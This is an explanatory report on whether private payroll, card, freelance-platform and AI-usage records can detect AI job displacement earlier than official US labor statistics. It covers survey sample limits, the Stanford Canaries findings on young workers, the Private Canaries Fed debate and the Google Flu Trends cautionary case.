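# Payroll, Card, Freelance and AI Usage Data as Early Warnings of AI Job Displacement

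## What official labor statistics miss and what private records contain

Labor statistics are the counts of jobs, workers, pay and unemployment that governments publish regularly. In the United States, most come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau, which designed their main series to track the whole economy through recessions and recoveries. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have wanted to use these statistics for a narrower purpose, to detect whether artificial intelligence is taking over paid work. But the official series are published with a delay and contain little data on any single occupation or age group, so some researchers have turned to records that companies keep for their own use, such as payrolls, card payments, freelance contracts and logs of AI use. They hope to find an early warning indicator, a data series that changes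 before the harm appears in the statistics policymakers normally act on.

Labor substitution means AI doing work that people were paid to do, as when a translation agency uses AI to translate manuals it used to send to a translator. Displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or openings that results from substitution. If the translator moves to legal contracts at the same pay, substitution has occurred without the loss of a job. Complementary use, which the AI developer Anthropic calls "augmentation" in its data, means AI helping a worker do a task without taking it over, as when the translator asks a model for alternative phrasings. Logs of AI use can show substitution or complementary use, but finding displacement requires data on jobs, hours or openings.

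National payroll and unemployment figures show little change. US employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026 and unemployment fell to 4.0 percent, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The rate fell because people left the labor force, which shrank by about 178,000. From March to October, the rate had stayed between 4.1 and 4.3 percent. The smallest statistically significant monthly change in payrolls is about 122,000 jobs, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), so the November loss is hard to distinguish from zero.

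Totals this steady can hide severe job losses within one age group. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4 percent of employment in the payroll sample behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). If their share is the same nationally, losing one in ten of those jobs over three years would mean more than a million jobs lost. Yet that would lower the national count by only about 32,000 a month, roughly a quarter of the smallest monthly change that BLS can distinguish from noise.

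### What each official source counts

The unemployment rate comes from the Current Population Survey (CPS), or household survey. Each month Census interviewers try to reach about 60,000 eligible households, by visit or telephone, and ask what each member did during the week containing the 12th. One person generally answers for the whole household, the Census Bureau explains. Anyone who did any paid work at all that week counts as employed. An unemployed person is someone who had no work, was available for it and had looked for it in the previous four weeks (people awaiting recall from a layoff need not have looked). The survey's great strength is that it covers people without jobs as well as people with them, and records age and occupation for both. Its weakness is that fewer people answer. The response rate fell from 87 percent in 2015 to 69 percent in 2025, the Government Accountability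 Office, Congress's audit agency, found in GAO's *Federal Statistics* (2026). It touched 64 percent in November 2025, according to Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?*

The monthly jobs figure comes from the Current Employment Statistics (CES) survey, for which BLS collects payroll counts from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. Their roughly 622,000 worksites hold about 26 percent of nonfarm payroll jobs. This large sample makes the survey far more precise than the household survey, where a change in total employment has to reach about 650,000 to be statistically significant. But employers report jobs, hours and earnings by industry, with no breakdown by occupation or age, and the survey leaves out the self-employed, including most freelancers. The figures are also revised for months after they first appear. In 2024, BLS had about 60 percent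 of employer reports by the first release and about 90 percent by the third. According to GAO, BLS first put job growth in July 2023 at 187,000, then revised it to 157,000, 236,000 and 184,000, and in February 2025 to 148,000.

Some of those corrections come from benchmarking, or adjusting a partial source to match a complete or representative count. Here, that count is based on the Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages (QCEW), which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles from the tax records employers file with state unemployment insurance programs. The QCEW covers more than 95 percent of US jobs. BLS's *County Employment and Wages* (2026) gives 154.8 million jobs at 12.4 million establishments for March 2026, and it came out on August 28, five months later. The data are broken down by county and industry but not by occupation, because most states do not require employers to include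 it in those filings.

The Census Bureau joins similar state records to demographic data to produce the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which show hires, departures and earnings by workers' age as well as by industry and place. The joining takes time, and the figures lag events by most of a year. They also don't identify workers' occupations.

BLS measures job openings with the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey (JOLTS), which samples about 21,000 establishments a month. The survey counts an opening only if the work could start within 30 days. According to the Richmond Fed's *Public and Private Labor Market Data*, this rule dates to the survey's beginnings in the early 2000s. JOLTS can therefore miss cuts to entry-level hiring when they happen. If a company advertises in autumn for graduates to start the next summer, those jobs do not count as openings, so a cut to its graduate program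 would not show up as fewer openings at the time.

The American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to roughly 3.5 million addresses a year, is the most detailed source on people. It records occupation and age, and its samples are large enough to study many small groups. Single-year results normally appear the following September, so a job lost in January 2026 would first show up in the autumn of 2027.

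Most of these programs predate the question of AI. The exception is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The Census Bureau divides its sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and surveys one panel every two weeks, so each business reports once every 12 weeks. In a 2024 filing, the bureau expected at least 30 percent of them to respond. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17 to 20 percent of businesses said they had used AI in the past two weeks, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Before November 2025, the question asked about AI "in producing goods or services". It now covers "any business function", so figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable. Estimates also depend on whether firms or individuals are surveyed. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that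 18 percent of firms said they used AI at the end of 2025, while 41 percent of individuals said they used generative AI for work.

| Source | Unit counted | Frequency | Usual delay | Occupation? | Age? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPS | People, by work status | Monthly | About 3 weeks | Yes | Yes |
| CES | Payroll jobs | Monthly | About 3 weeks, then revisions | No | No |
| QCEW | Nearly all payroll jobs | Quarterly | About 5 months | No | No |
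| Quarterly Workforce Indicators | Jobs, hires and departures | Quarterly | Most of a year | No | Yes |
| JOLTS | Openings, hires, quits, layoffs | Monthly | About 5 weeks | No | No |
| American Community Survey | People, in detail | Yearly | About 9 months after the year ends | Yes | Yes |
| BTOS | Businesses, including AI use | Every two weeks | Weeks | No | No |

Looking for AI's effect on a group such as young programmers requires timely data on both occupation and age. Among official statistics, only the household survey provides the two together every month.

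### Why small groups disappear

The household survey had the same sample size in 2026 as in 1981, although the population it describes grew by 61 percent. Response rates have also fallen, so each respondent now represents about 3,500 people, up from about 2,100 twenty years ago, according to the *Report to the Appropriations Committees on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). A net change of fewer than 50 answers can move the national unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points.

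The survey put total employment at 163.6 million in October 2026. With 730 occupations, about the number in the Stanford payroll data, the average occupation would have 224,000 workers, and the survey's sample would include 64 of them, counting all ages.

A cell (one occupation at one age) with 150 respondents is a generous case, representing roughly half a million people. If chance alone decides who lands in the sample, a count of *n* people typically varies by about the square root of *n*. For 150 respondents, that is about 12.25, or 8.2 percent. To tell whether the group has shrunk, a researcher has to compare two such counts, each with its own error. If the errors are independent, the combined error is √(8.2² + 8.2²), or about 12 percent.

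If employment in this group actually fell by 10 percent, the drop would be smaller than one standard error of the comparison. BLS generally uses a 90 percent confidence level, which requires a change of about 1.6 standard errors, so the measured drop would have to reach 18 or 19 percent to count as statistically significant. For a 10 percent drop to meet that standard, the survey would need a little over 500 respondents from this group in each period, representing about 1.8 million people.

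This simple calculation leaves out several factors, some of which reduce the error and some of which increase it. The two samples are not independent, because each household answers for four months, is left out for eight and then answers for another four (Miller and Pitts, 2026, *More than Missing Data*). By design, about three quarters of the sample carries over from one month to the next, and half from one year to the next. Most people who answer twice are in the same line of work both times, which cancels part of the error in the estimated change. But the Census Bureau draws households in geographic clusters and gives some answers more weight than others, so 150 respondents provide less information than 150 people picked independently. Pooling several months steadies the estimate, but less than pooling independent samples would, since many of the same people are in every month. A twelve-month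 average is also slow to show a change.

Pooling data does not remove bias. Miller and Pitts cite research in which people who reported being out of work were more likely to miss later interviews, which would make unemployment look too low. Studies that GAO reviewed found only limited bias of this kind in the headline unemployment rate, though none covered the period after 2021.

### From jobs to tasks

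A larger sample would still miss what happens inside a job. A claims clerk at an insurer might have spent her mornings writing letters that a model now drafts, leaving her that time for disputed claims. Although a model now does half her tasks, the household survey still counts her as one employed person in the same occupation, and the employer survey still counts one job. Those counts will change only if her employer cuts the position or leaves it empty when she goes. If her hours were cut sharply, the household survey would record the shorter week but still count her as employed.

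The Census Bureau has begun to ask about tasks directly. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the bureau, uses a supplement to the BTOS covering November 2025 to January 2026. Workers used AI in work-related tasks in 23 percent of firms. Of the users, 66 percent relied on AI solely to augment tasks, and AI-related decreases in employment occurred in 2 percent of firms. This evidence is representative and points mostly to complementary use. But it is self-reported by businesses, and the share of firms with decreases does not show how many jobs were lost or in which occupations.

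Researchers use two public resources to connect tasks with occupations. The Standard Occupational Classification gives every kind of job a six-digit code, so that "customer care associate" and "call center agent" can fall in the same group. O*NET, a database sponsored by the Department of Labor, lists what people in each occupation do, with about 19,000 task descriptions across roughly 900 occupations.

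An AI exposure score turns those lists into a number for how much of an occupation's work AI could do, or how much researchers observe it doing. The most widely used score comes from *GPTs Are GPTs*, a 2024 *Science* paper by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. Human raters and, separately, the model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes with no loss of quality. A task is directly exposed if a chat model alone could save that much time, indirectly exposed if it would take extra software built around the model, and otherwise unexposed. The common version of the score adds the share of directly exposed tasks to half the share of indirectly exposed ones. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, three directly exposed and four indirectly, would score 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5.

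That calculation does not separate substitution from complementary use. Halving the time a task takes might let a firm employ fewer people, or let the same people do more. The raters also made their judgments in 2023, about the models of that time. The scores also do not account for customers buying more when AI makes a service cheaper, a limitation Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes in its own measures.

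Most studies use the scores only to rank occupations and divide them into exposure quintiles, from least to most exposed. Each quintile contains a fifth of the occupations, but the number of workers can differ greatly between quintiles. In the Stanford payroll sample, the least exposed quintile held 6.4 percent of employment in November 2022 and the most exposed held 38.3 percent.

### Four kinds of company record

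Employers create payroll records when they pay workers. ADP, the largest payroll processor that researchers use, handles pay for more than 26 million US workers, and Gusto does so for over 400,000 small businesses. In the data researchers use, each row covers one worker in one month and lists the employer, age, occupation code and pay. ADP has the data as soon as a pay run ends and publishes a national estimate each month, usually two days before the BLS report. Stanford's researchers use a balanced panel, which includes only firms present in every month of the study. Its 25,000 firms employed 4.6 million workers with an occupation code in November 2022. In that sample, employment of the youngest workers has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI. A narrow group of workers with almost no respondents in the household survey can number in the thousands in payroll data. However, payroll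 data don't cover people without pay. Someone whose rows stop may be unemployed, retired or working for a firm that uses another processor, which is why, as the Richmond Fed points out, private firms struggle to measure unemployment.

Card and invoice records come from companies such as Ramp, which issues corporate cards and pays bills for businesses. Each row records one payment to a supplier, with the date, the paying firm, the supplier, the amount and sometimes a spending category or the invoice text. The card company sees the payment within days. These records can show that a firm has started paying an AI developer and stopped paying a freelance platform, but they contain no information about employees or tasks, and they don't show whether the firm uses the AI subscription it pays for.

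Clients use online labor marketplaces, such as Upwork and Fiverr, to hire freelancers for single projects. The platform records each project's posting, the freelancers' bids, the client's choice, the payment and the review. Depending on the study, a row of data is either one posting, with its date, category, description and budget, or one freelancer's jobs and earnings in a month. Outsiders can collect public postings on the day they appear, but the platform keeps the complete payment records. A project is a single piece of work, so it is much closer to a task than a job is. Official employer counts leave out nearly all of these freelancers.

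Records of AI use are the logs an AI developer keeps when someone talks to its model or when other software calls the model through a programming interface (API usage, mostly by businesses). Each record contains a request, a response, a time and an account. For its Economic Index, Anthropic uses a model to sort samples of these exchanges by O*NET task and by whether the user hands over the whole task (automation) or works on it with the model (augmentation). Anthropic has its logs immediately, but everyone else has to wait for its periodic reports, which give totals by task or occupation. These logs show the work itself more directly than any other source, but the occupation is guessed from the content, and a student debugging homework can look much like a programmer at work. Automation in this sense also doesn't necessarily mean that a model has replaced paid labor, since people give models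 plenty of work that nobody was ever paid to do.

### An order of events to test

The four sources cover successive stages of a plausible path from AI adoption to job loss. A firm buys access to AI, and the purchase appears in card and invoice data. Its staff or software then apply the AI to particular tasks, which usage logs record. Where the AI does well, the firm cuts contract work first, because it can drop freelancers without severance, and freelance platforms register fewer postings. Next it leaves vacancies unfilled, so fewer new names join the payroll. Employment falls last, and the decline appears in payroll records before it appears in the official counts.

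If events happen in this order, purchases and freelance postings could give months of notice. Payroll data would offer a smaller advantage. They would describe the same jobs as the official statistics, but sooner and in finer detail.

This order is a hypothesis, and there are already reasons to doubt parts of it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers sometimes use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it, and that some firms adopt AI without any use in workers' tasks. A firm's purchase of AI and its workers' use of it can therefore happen in either order, or one can happen without the other. If AI lowers a firm's costs, the firm may win customers and hire more people. Another firm may freeze hiring because its managers expect AI to do the work later, so openings fall before AI replaces any labor. An early series counts as a warning only if its movements precede job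 losses in the same occupations or firms often enough that a government acting on them would be right more often than wrong.

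## The case for private records as an early warning

Economists who look for AI's effects in company records mostly accept that official statistics are the better guide to the economy as a whole, but they make the case for private records when studying small groups of workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen argue in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that measuring AI's effect on employment requires data that arrive quickly, describe workers in detail and come from administrative records, and that no official source meets all three requirements. The household survey is too small, and state tax filings arrive months late and omit occupations. The three Stanford economists therefore used ADP's payroll records. In their August 2026 revision, they estimate that young workers' employment in AI-exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with less exposed jobs.

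Another gap is that federal surveys often record only whether a firm uses AI, and nothing links that answer to what happens to the firm's workers (Beech, 2026). In *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a brief for the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, Beech concludes that federal data cannot yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labor market.

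### Why speed is not enough

In ordinary times, private records are only slightly faster than the monthly jobs report. ADP (2026) publishes a national estimate on most Tuesdays with a lag of about two weeks, while BLS takes about three weeks to publish its count. Each ADP estimate is a four-week average. The one published on May 19, 2026 was a gain of 42,250 jobs a week for the four weeks to May 2.

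The lead grows when the economy moves suddenly. In late March 2020, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, had internal weekly estimates from ADP data that showed employment collapsing. The BLS report that showed large declines came out more than a month later, former Fed economist Claudia Sahm recalls in an article for the IMF (2025). ADP later stopped sharing its data with the Fed. However, *Lessons Learned from the Use of Nontraditional Data during COVID-19* (2023), a chapter published by the Hamilton Project, also covers cases in which private data did not help policy decisions.

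No labor market evidence so far suggests that AI affects jobs as quickly as a lockdown, so getting data a few days earlier matters little here. It is more useful to compare private records with official data of similar detail. The August revision of the Stanford paper includes payrolls through June 2026, about a year before the American Community Survey will normally cover the same months.

Details such as workers' ages matter because employers can cut labor without laying anyone off. A hypothetical customer service department of 100 people, 20 of them aged 22 to 25, hires five 22-year-olds a year and loses five older workers. If it cuts hiring from five to three because a chatbot now answers the simple questions, after a year its total staff falls by 2 percent, to 98, but the group aged 22 to 25 falls by 10 percent, to 18. After four years the department is down 8 percent and its youngest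 group 40 percent. This is consistent with the finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that the divergence comes mainly from reduced hiring of young workers and much less from departures.

Young workers' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has been shrinking by 3.8 percent a year, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. If young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else, this decline would lower annual growth in total employment by only about a tenth of a percentage point, which would barely show in a national total.

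Job platforms can add data on applicants, which the official survey of openings does not collect. The Richmond Fed describes data from a large job search site covering more than 130 million applications from January 2020 to November 2025. The data show who applied for which postings each day, by place and detailed occupation.

Researchers need administrative records such as payroll files because these let them distinguish new hires from departures and compare exposed and unexposed workers at the same employer. A retailer that is losing customers will probably cut both programmers and warehouse staff, so if only the young programmers' jobs disappear, the retailer's general troubles are a less likely explanation. The November 2025 version of the Stanford paper made this comparison across many firms and found a 16 percent relative decline in employment for young workers in exposed occupations.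 The household survey cannot be used for this test because it does not sample whole workplaces.

### Testing private data on the monthly jobs report

Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in 2026, is the most prominent official to complain about survey data. In June he said that most of the data central bankers use "come with old-fashioned survey methods", according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference* (2026). He added that the surveys lack the response rates the Fed needs and that some of their questions suited the economy of a generation ago. He said the monthly payroll figure might be "an echo of history that's quite useful on its third revision", whereas company chiefs run their businesses on real-time information that is not "subject to much revision". He announced task forces, including one to evaluate new data sources and another on productivity and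 jobs, which will study AI. He hoped most of them would finish by the end of the year.

The complaint about response rates applies to business surveys as well as the household survey. The San Francisco Fed's *Do Low Survey Response Rates Threaten Data Dependence?* describes declines in several, including the one behind the monthly jobs figure. The comparison with company chiefs is a weaker argument. A retailer knows its own sales exactly, but to estimate national employment a payroll processor must scale up from its clients, and then it has to revise its estimates too. ADP first put the average gain for the four weeks to February 21, 2026 at 15,500 jobs a week, and by May it had revised that to 14,750.

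Warsh still relies on official figures. At the Jackson Hole conference in August, Warsh warned in *In Our Time* (2026) against policy "based on stale or inaccurate data" and against relying on isolated data points. But to assess the job market, Warsh used the official unemployment rate, then 4.1 percent, and claims for unemployment benefits. Warsh named recent graduates as an area of concern, judged the labor market consistent with full employment, and left open whether AI would complement workers or compete with them.

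*Private Canaries: The Value of Private-Sector Data for U.S. Monetary Policy Making* examines whether private data would improve the Fed's decisions. Five economists presented it in New York on March 6, 2026. Chicago Booth's *2026 US Monetary Policy Forum* (2026) lists them as Yuriy Gorodnichenko of Berkeley, Anil Kashyap of Chicago Booth, Fiona Greig of Vanguard, Michael Feroli of JP Morgan and Nela Richardson of ADP. The last three work for the companies that supplied the data, and those companies gain if policymakers come to value such data.

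ADP contributed payroll data, and the JPMorganChase Institute, the bank's research arm, contributed checking account transactions. Vanguard, which administers 401(k) retirement plans for employers, contributed data on incomes and hiring. Vanguard (2026) defines its net hires rate as new plan enrollments minus separations, divided by the number of active participants.

The economists combined the private series into an index and tested whether adding it to official data improved forecasts. It improved forecasts of the monthly change in private payrolls, both the first BLS figure and the revised one two months later, according to Reuters' *Blend of private and official data would better guide the Fed*. It also improved forecasts of job growth six months ahead and helped predict consumer price inflation. ADP Research's *Private canaries* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that forecasts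 improved but not by how much, so it is unclear whether the gains are large enough to change many decisions.

Statistical theory predicts some gain. If two sources measure the same quantity with equal and independent errors, averaging them reduces the error by about 29 percent. An earlier NBER working paper, *Improving the Accuracy of Economic Measurement with Multiple Data Sources*, applied this reasoning to the BLS employer survey and ADP's records. It describes the two samples as roughly equal in size and argues that combining them reduces the error in both.

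*Private Canaries* offers a further reason to use private data, which is that they are strongest where government surveys may be weakest, on smaller firms and lower-income workers. Any extra information about these groups has to come mostly from ADP and the bank, because Vanguard's data come from workplace retirement plans. Only about half of earners have access to such a plan, and they tend to be the better paid half, as Greig, Hahn and colleagues (2024) note in describing Vanguard's data. Employers that offer 401(k) plans also tend to be larger and older.

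The paper uses the summer of 2025 as a case study. ADP's data had pointed to a weakening job market since the spring, while the first BLS reports for May and June showed strong gains. BLS then revised most of those gains away, President Trump fired its commissioner, and the Fed cut interest rates in September. The paper suggests that private data might have justified a quarter-point cut earlier. Fed governor Christopher Waller made that argument at the time, citing ADP, and dissented when the Fed held rates in July. The episode shows that the signal was available and that someone could act on it. But the economists chose this case knowing how it ended, and a fair test would also count the months when ADP weakened and BLS turned out to be right.

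An independent check suggests that ADP's payroll data are a useful but loose guide to official private payrolls. Econbrowser's *Nowcasting January Private NFP* (2026), a post on an economics blog, compared monthly changes in the two series from 2022 to 2025. ADP's changes accounted for about half of the variation in the official ones, down from 58 percent before ADP revised its series in early 2026. An extra 10,000 jobs in ADP's monthly change now goes with about 6,100 more in the official one, compared with about 10,000 before the revision.

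### What two Reserve Bank presidents made of it

Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed and Anna Paulson of the Philadelphia Fed replied to the paper at the forum. Both agreed that private data complement official statistics and cannot replace them.

In *Private Canaries*, a set of slides with the same title as the paper, Daly (2026) gave two answers to the question of whether private data help, "Not Always" and then "But Sometimes". The first answer came with a chart of ADP and BLS employment since 2010. The two series have a correlation of 0.98, although by January 2026 they were 3 million jobs apart. Any two series that grow over 15 years will be closely correlated, so the correlation is weak evidence by itself, but it does suggest that in most months a second count of total jobs adds little to the first. The example for the second answer was April 2020, when BLS reported only 700,000 jobs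 lost in March and the Fed could see from ADP's data that far worse was happening.

Much of Daly's evidence predates the current enthusiasm for private data. In the 1990s Alan Greenspan, then Fed chair, found signs of a productivity boom in corporate profits and business anecdotes. In November 2000 the president of the St. Louis Fed relayed a FedEx contact's report that packages were getting lighter and more of them were going by ground, a hint of the coming downturn. In 2022 the Fed used rents listed on Zillow to help forecast inflation. A different source mattered each time, and it would have been hard to predict which. Daly also pointed out that the job market was only one of many uncertainties in 2025. Fed officials' estimates of where interest rates should settle in the long run ranged from 2.5 to 3.9 percent, so better payroll data alone would not have settled the argument over a rate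 cut.

In *Discussion Points on "Private Canaries"*, Paulson (2026) compared the policymaker's job to assembling a mosaic from incomplete tiles and warned the audience to "Beware of shiny objects!" Paulson argued that the most valuable data give consistent and timely notice of turning points. The United States has had only 12 recessions since 1950, so judging whether an indicator does this takes a long history. Most private series, unlike public ones, lack that history. ADP's series in Daly's chart begins in 2010 and includes only one recession, in 2020, which was so abrupt that almost any fast measure would have caught it.

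### From forecasting payrolls to detecting displacement

Paulson's objection applies with more force to AI. *Private Canaries* predicts a number that BLS publishes soon afterwards, so its predictions can be checked every month, and the ADP and BLS series have overlapped for more than 190 months since 2010. But no agency counts the jobs lost to AI, even years later, and economists still disagree about whether AI has displaced workers on any scale. Since that has happened at most once, nobody can calculate how often an indicator gives false alarms about it.

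The forecasting results show that payroll records follow real changes in employment closely enough to be useful, and don't mostly reflect ADP winning and losing clients. But those results are for a different series from the one researchers use to study AI. ADP adjusts its national report to the official Quarterly Census once a year and, since January 2026, every quarter as well, according to ADP Research. The Stanford sample has no such adjustment.

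More detailed data also creates more chances for error. If a researcher tested each of the 730 occupations in the Stanford data at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 36 would appear to have changed even if none had. Brynjolfsson and colleagues limit this danger by sorting occupations into five groups using exposure scores that other researchers had made for another purpose, so they could not choose the groups after seeing which occupations had lost jobs. They first reported the divergence in August 2025, and it has widened steadily since. New data could just as easily have closed it, and few findings in this field have held up even this well as new data arrived.

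The case that payroll data can detect a problem among young workers early is much stronger than the case that they can predict harm to other workers. The canary comparison implies prediction, because the gas that killed a canary would soon reach the miners. If employers are using AI to do without beginners while keeping experienced staff indefinitely, payroll data have found a real harm to young people but no warning for anyone else. If the same tools later take over senior work, the harm to young workers will have been an early warning. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no evidence of economy-wide displacement and no comparable gap among experienced workers, and they describe their findings as early, descriptive indicators.

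### The Canaries Dashboard

Since June 2026 the Stanford lab has published its payroll measures on a public website, the Canaries Dashboard, in partnership with ADP Research. The dashboard is one of three parts of the AI Economic Indicators. The second, the Takeoff Tracker, follows 12 national series for signs of explosive growth driven by AI. As of May 2026, it rated the evidence as absent in seven, mild in three and strong in two. One of the two, the share of income going to capital, has been rising for a long time. The third part, the Adoption Monitor, collects surveys of AI use.

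The dashboard tracks employment by age and exposure quintile in the lab's five-year balanced panel of ADP firms. A second set of charts ranks occupations by how people use Anthropic's models in them. Young workers' employment has done worse in occupations where users hand whole tasks to the models, but shows no clear relationship with the share of collaborative use.

The results for women show why a comparison group is useful. Over the latest year, employment of women aged 22 to 25 fell by 5.4 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 3.6 percent in the least exposed, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. Most of the decline in the most exposed occupations would therefore need an explanation other than AI. Among men of the same age, employment fell by 3.1 percent in the most exposed occupations and rose by 1.1 percent in the least exposed.

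The lab updates the dashboard monthly, and an update of October 21, 2026 still showed the pattern among young workers. The dashboard's five-year window moves forward each month. If the design stays the same, the window ending in November 2027 will begin in December 2022, after the release of ChatGPT, and the charts will lose the starting point they now use.

ADP's account of the dashboard goes further than the lab's. Richardson, in *Taking the guesswork out of AI prognostications*, calls it an "early indicator system" that has already shown AI's effects on software development and customer service, while the lab says the dashboard measures a correlation. The dashboard's charts show employment trends without the statistical controls in the research paper. With the fullest set of controls, the decline in exposed occupations becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the lab thinks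 other causes probably drove the earlier declines. Someone watching the raw trends in 2023 could have raised the alarm about AI too soon.

Outsiders can check some of this material more easily than the rest. ADP offers downloads of its weekly estimates, with 12 weeks of history, and of the historical series it simulated for *Private Canaries*. In June 2026 readers noticed that a file of ADP's employment history did not match its published weekly figures. ADP had used an outdated reference file, and it posted a corrected version. The dashboard page describes its method but mentions no download of the numbers behind its charts, and the individual payroll records are not public. Greig (2023), who later co-wrote *Private Canaries*, listed the lack of public individual records among the drawbacks of private data in *The Importance of Private Sector Data to Federal Statistics*, along with unpredictable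 release schedules, samples that do not represent the nation and opaque methods.

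## The case for letting official data decide

The federal government shut down for 43 days from October 1, 2025, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics published no jobs figures during that time. Investors and policymakers turned to private estimates, but two of the most prominent disagreed about September. ADP reported a loss of 32,000 jobs, while Revelio Labs, which builds workforce data from online professional profiles, reported a gain of 60,000. The Richmond Fed concludes that private estimates lose their reference point when official ones stop.

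Economists who favor official data accept that researchers can use private records to raise questions about AI and jobs. But they want those questions answered with a complete count or a sample in which every part of the economy had a known chance of selection. Without one of these, a researcher can't say how far a finding applies beyond the people in the data.

### What each source counts as employment

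The Richmond Fed compared ADP and Revelio with Gusto and with the official figures. All four measure "employment", but they count different things.

| Source | What puts someone in the count | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| BLS employer survey | An employer reports a paid job for the period including the 12th | A random sample with about 26 percent of payroll jobs |
| ADP | An employer that uses ADP has the person on its payroll | About a fifth of private-sector workers |
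| Revelio | An online profile lists a current job | More than 100 million profiles, about two thirds of employed people |
| Gusto | A small employer that uses Gusto has the person on its payroll | More than 400,000 firms, mostly with fewer than 50 workers |

These definitions can make the totals differ even if every record is accurate. A programmer who loses her job leaves the payroll at once, but she may not change her profile until she has found a new one. In a month of layoffs, the payroll total would then fall before the profile total.

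But the September disagreement is weaker evidence against private data than it looks. Both figures were smaller than about 122,000 jobs, the smallest monthly change that BLS can distinguish from zero, so an official report might not have settled which company was right. The BLS figure does have the advantage of a margin of error. BLS divides the employers in each state into 104 groups by industry and size, draws employers at random from each group and weights their answers. If it surveys two of the 100 employers in a group, each answer counts 50 times.

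Even a lopsided sample is usable if each business's chance of selection is known. Businesses with at least 1,000 workers hold 69 percent of the jobs in the BLS sample but 29 percent of jobs in the economy, according to the Richmond Fed's *Monthly Job Reports*, and the weights correct for this. Among ADP's clients the figure is 24 percent, much closer to the share in the economy. But employers choose ADP, and those that do may hire differently from other firms of the same size. Weighting by size cannot remove that difference, and adding more clients of the same kind does not shrink it.

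The official sample is no longer purely random either, because employers can decline to answer. Their response rate fell from 61 percent in April 2015 to 42.6 percent in March 2025. BLS limits the resulting error by benchmarking the survey to the Quarterly Census each year. ADP Research's *How representative is ADP employment data?* explains that ADP's national report relies on the same census. The report's accuracy therefore partly depends on the official count.

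Even with that help, ADP is an imprecise guide to single months. From 2022 to 2025 its estimate had the same sign as the BLS figure about 90 percent of the time. That is an easy test when employment grows in almost every month. LinkUp, which compiles data from employers' websites, scored 94 percent although its figures followed the official ones less closely than ADP's or Revelio's did. ADP came within 25 percent of the BLS figure in 46 percent of months, and Revelio did so in 23 percent. (These scores treat BLS as correct, although BLS revises its figures too.)

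ADP's largest error came during a crisis, when it estimated a loss of 6.1 million jobs for April 2020 and BLS recorded a loss of 19.6 million. The Fed's own estimates from ADP's records had shown the collapse, so the payroll data contained the warning even though ADP's published estimate badly understated it.

### Google Flu Trends

A fast private signal can also drift away from what it is supposed to measure. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, used Google searches to estimate the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Its estimates were about a day old, while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) needed one to two weeks to gather reports from clinics. In early tests the two series matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, *Detecting Influenza Epidemics Using Search Engine Query Data*, 2009).

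Google's flu estimates later stopped matching the CDC's data. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. They were more than 50 percent too high for the 2011–12 season and more than double the CDC's figure in early 2013.

Part of the problem was how Google chose its search terms. It compared 50 million candidate terms with only 1,152 data points from the CDC, so some were bound to match by chance. Searches about high school basketball, for example, track the flu because both are seasonal and occur in winter. Google's engineers removed those searches, but less obvious coincidences could have remained.

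Google also changed its search engine to suggest related searches and, later, to show possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could produce more flu searches from the same number of sick people. News coverage of a bad flu season could do the same.

Lazer and colleagues then compared Google's estimates with a simple forecast based on older CDC figures. Google's average error was 0.49 percentage points, and the simple forecast's was 0.31. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches contained useful information, but only alongside the slower official count. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

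Payroll data are less prone to this kind of drift, because each row records an actual job. The comparison with Google's flu estimates applies better to online profiles and logs of AI use, since people's habits and the companies' products both change. But researchers could check Google's estimates against the CDC's weekly counts, and they found the errors within a few seasons. Researchers studying AI's effect on jobs have no such count.

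### What the household survey shows about exposed workers

*AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025), a study for the Washington think tank Economic Innovation Group, looked for AI's effects in the Current Population Survey. It sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure and tracked the unemployment rate in each. Between 2022 and early 2025, the rate rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed workers and 0.94 points among the least exposed.

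Displaced workers might stop looking for work or change careers, which would keep them out of the unemployment rate. Eckhardt and Goldschlag therefore checked how many people had left the labor force a year later, and how many had moved to a less exposed occupation. Neither had become more common among the most exposed workers since 2022. Unemployment had crept up among young workers and recent graduates, but in exposed and less exposed occupations alike.

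The two economists repeated the analysis with five exposure measures, and the results were broadly similar. But on two of them, unemployment among the most exposed workers rose relative to everyone else, by about 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points. Both measures come from asking a language model which tasks AI could speed up.

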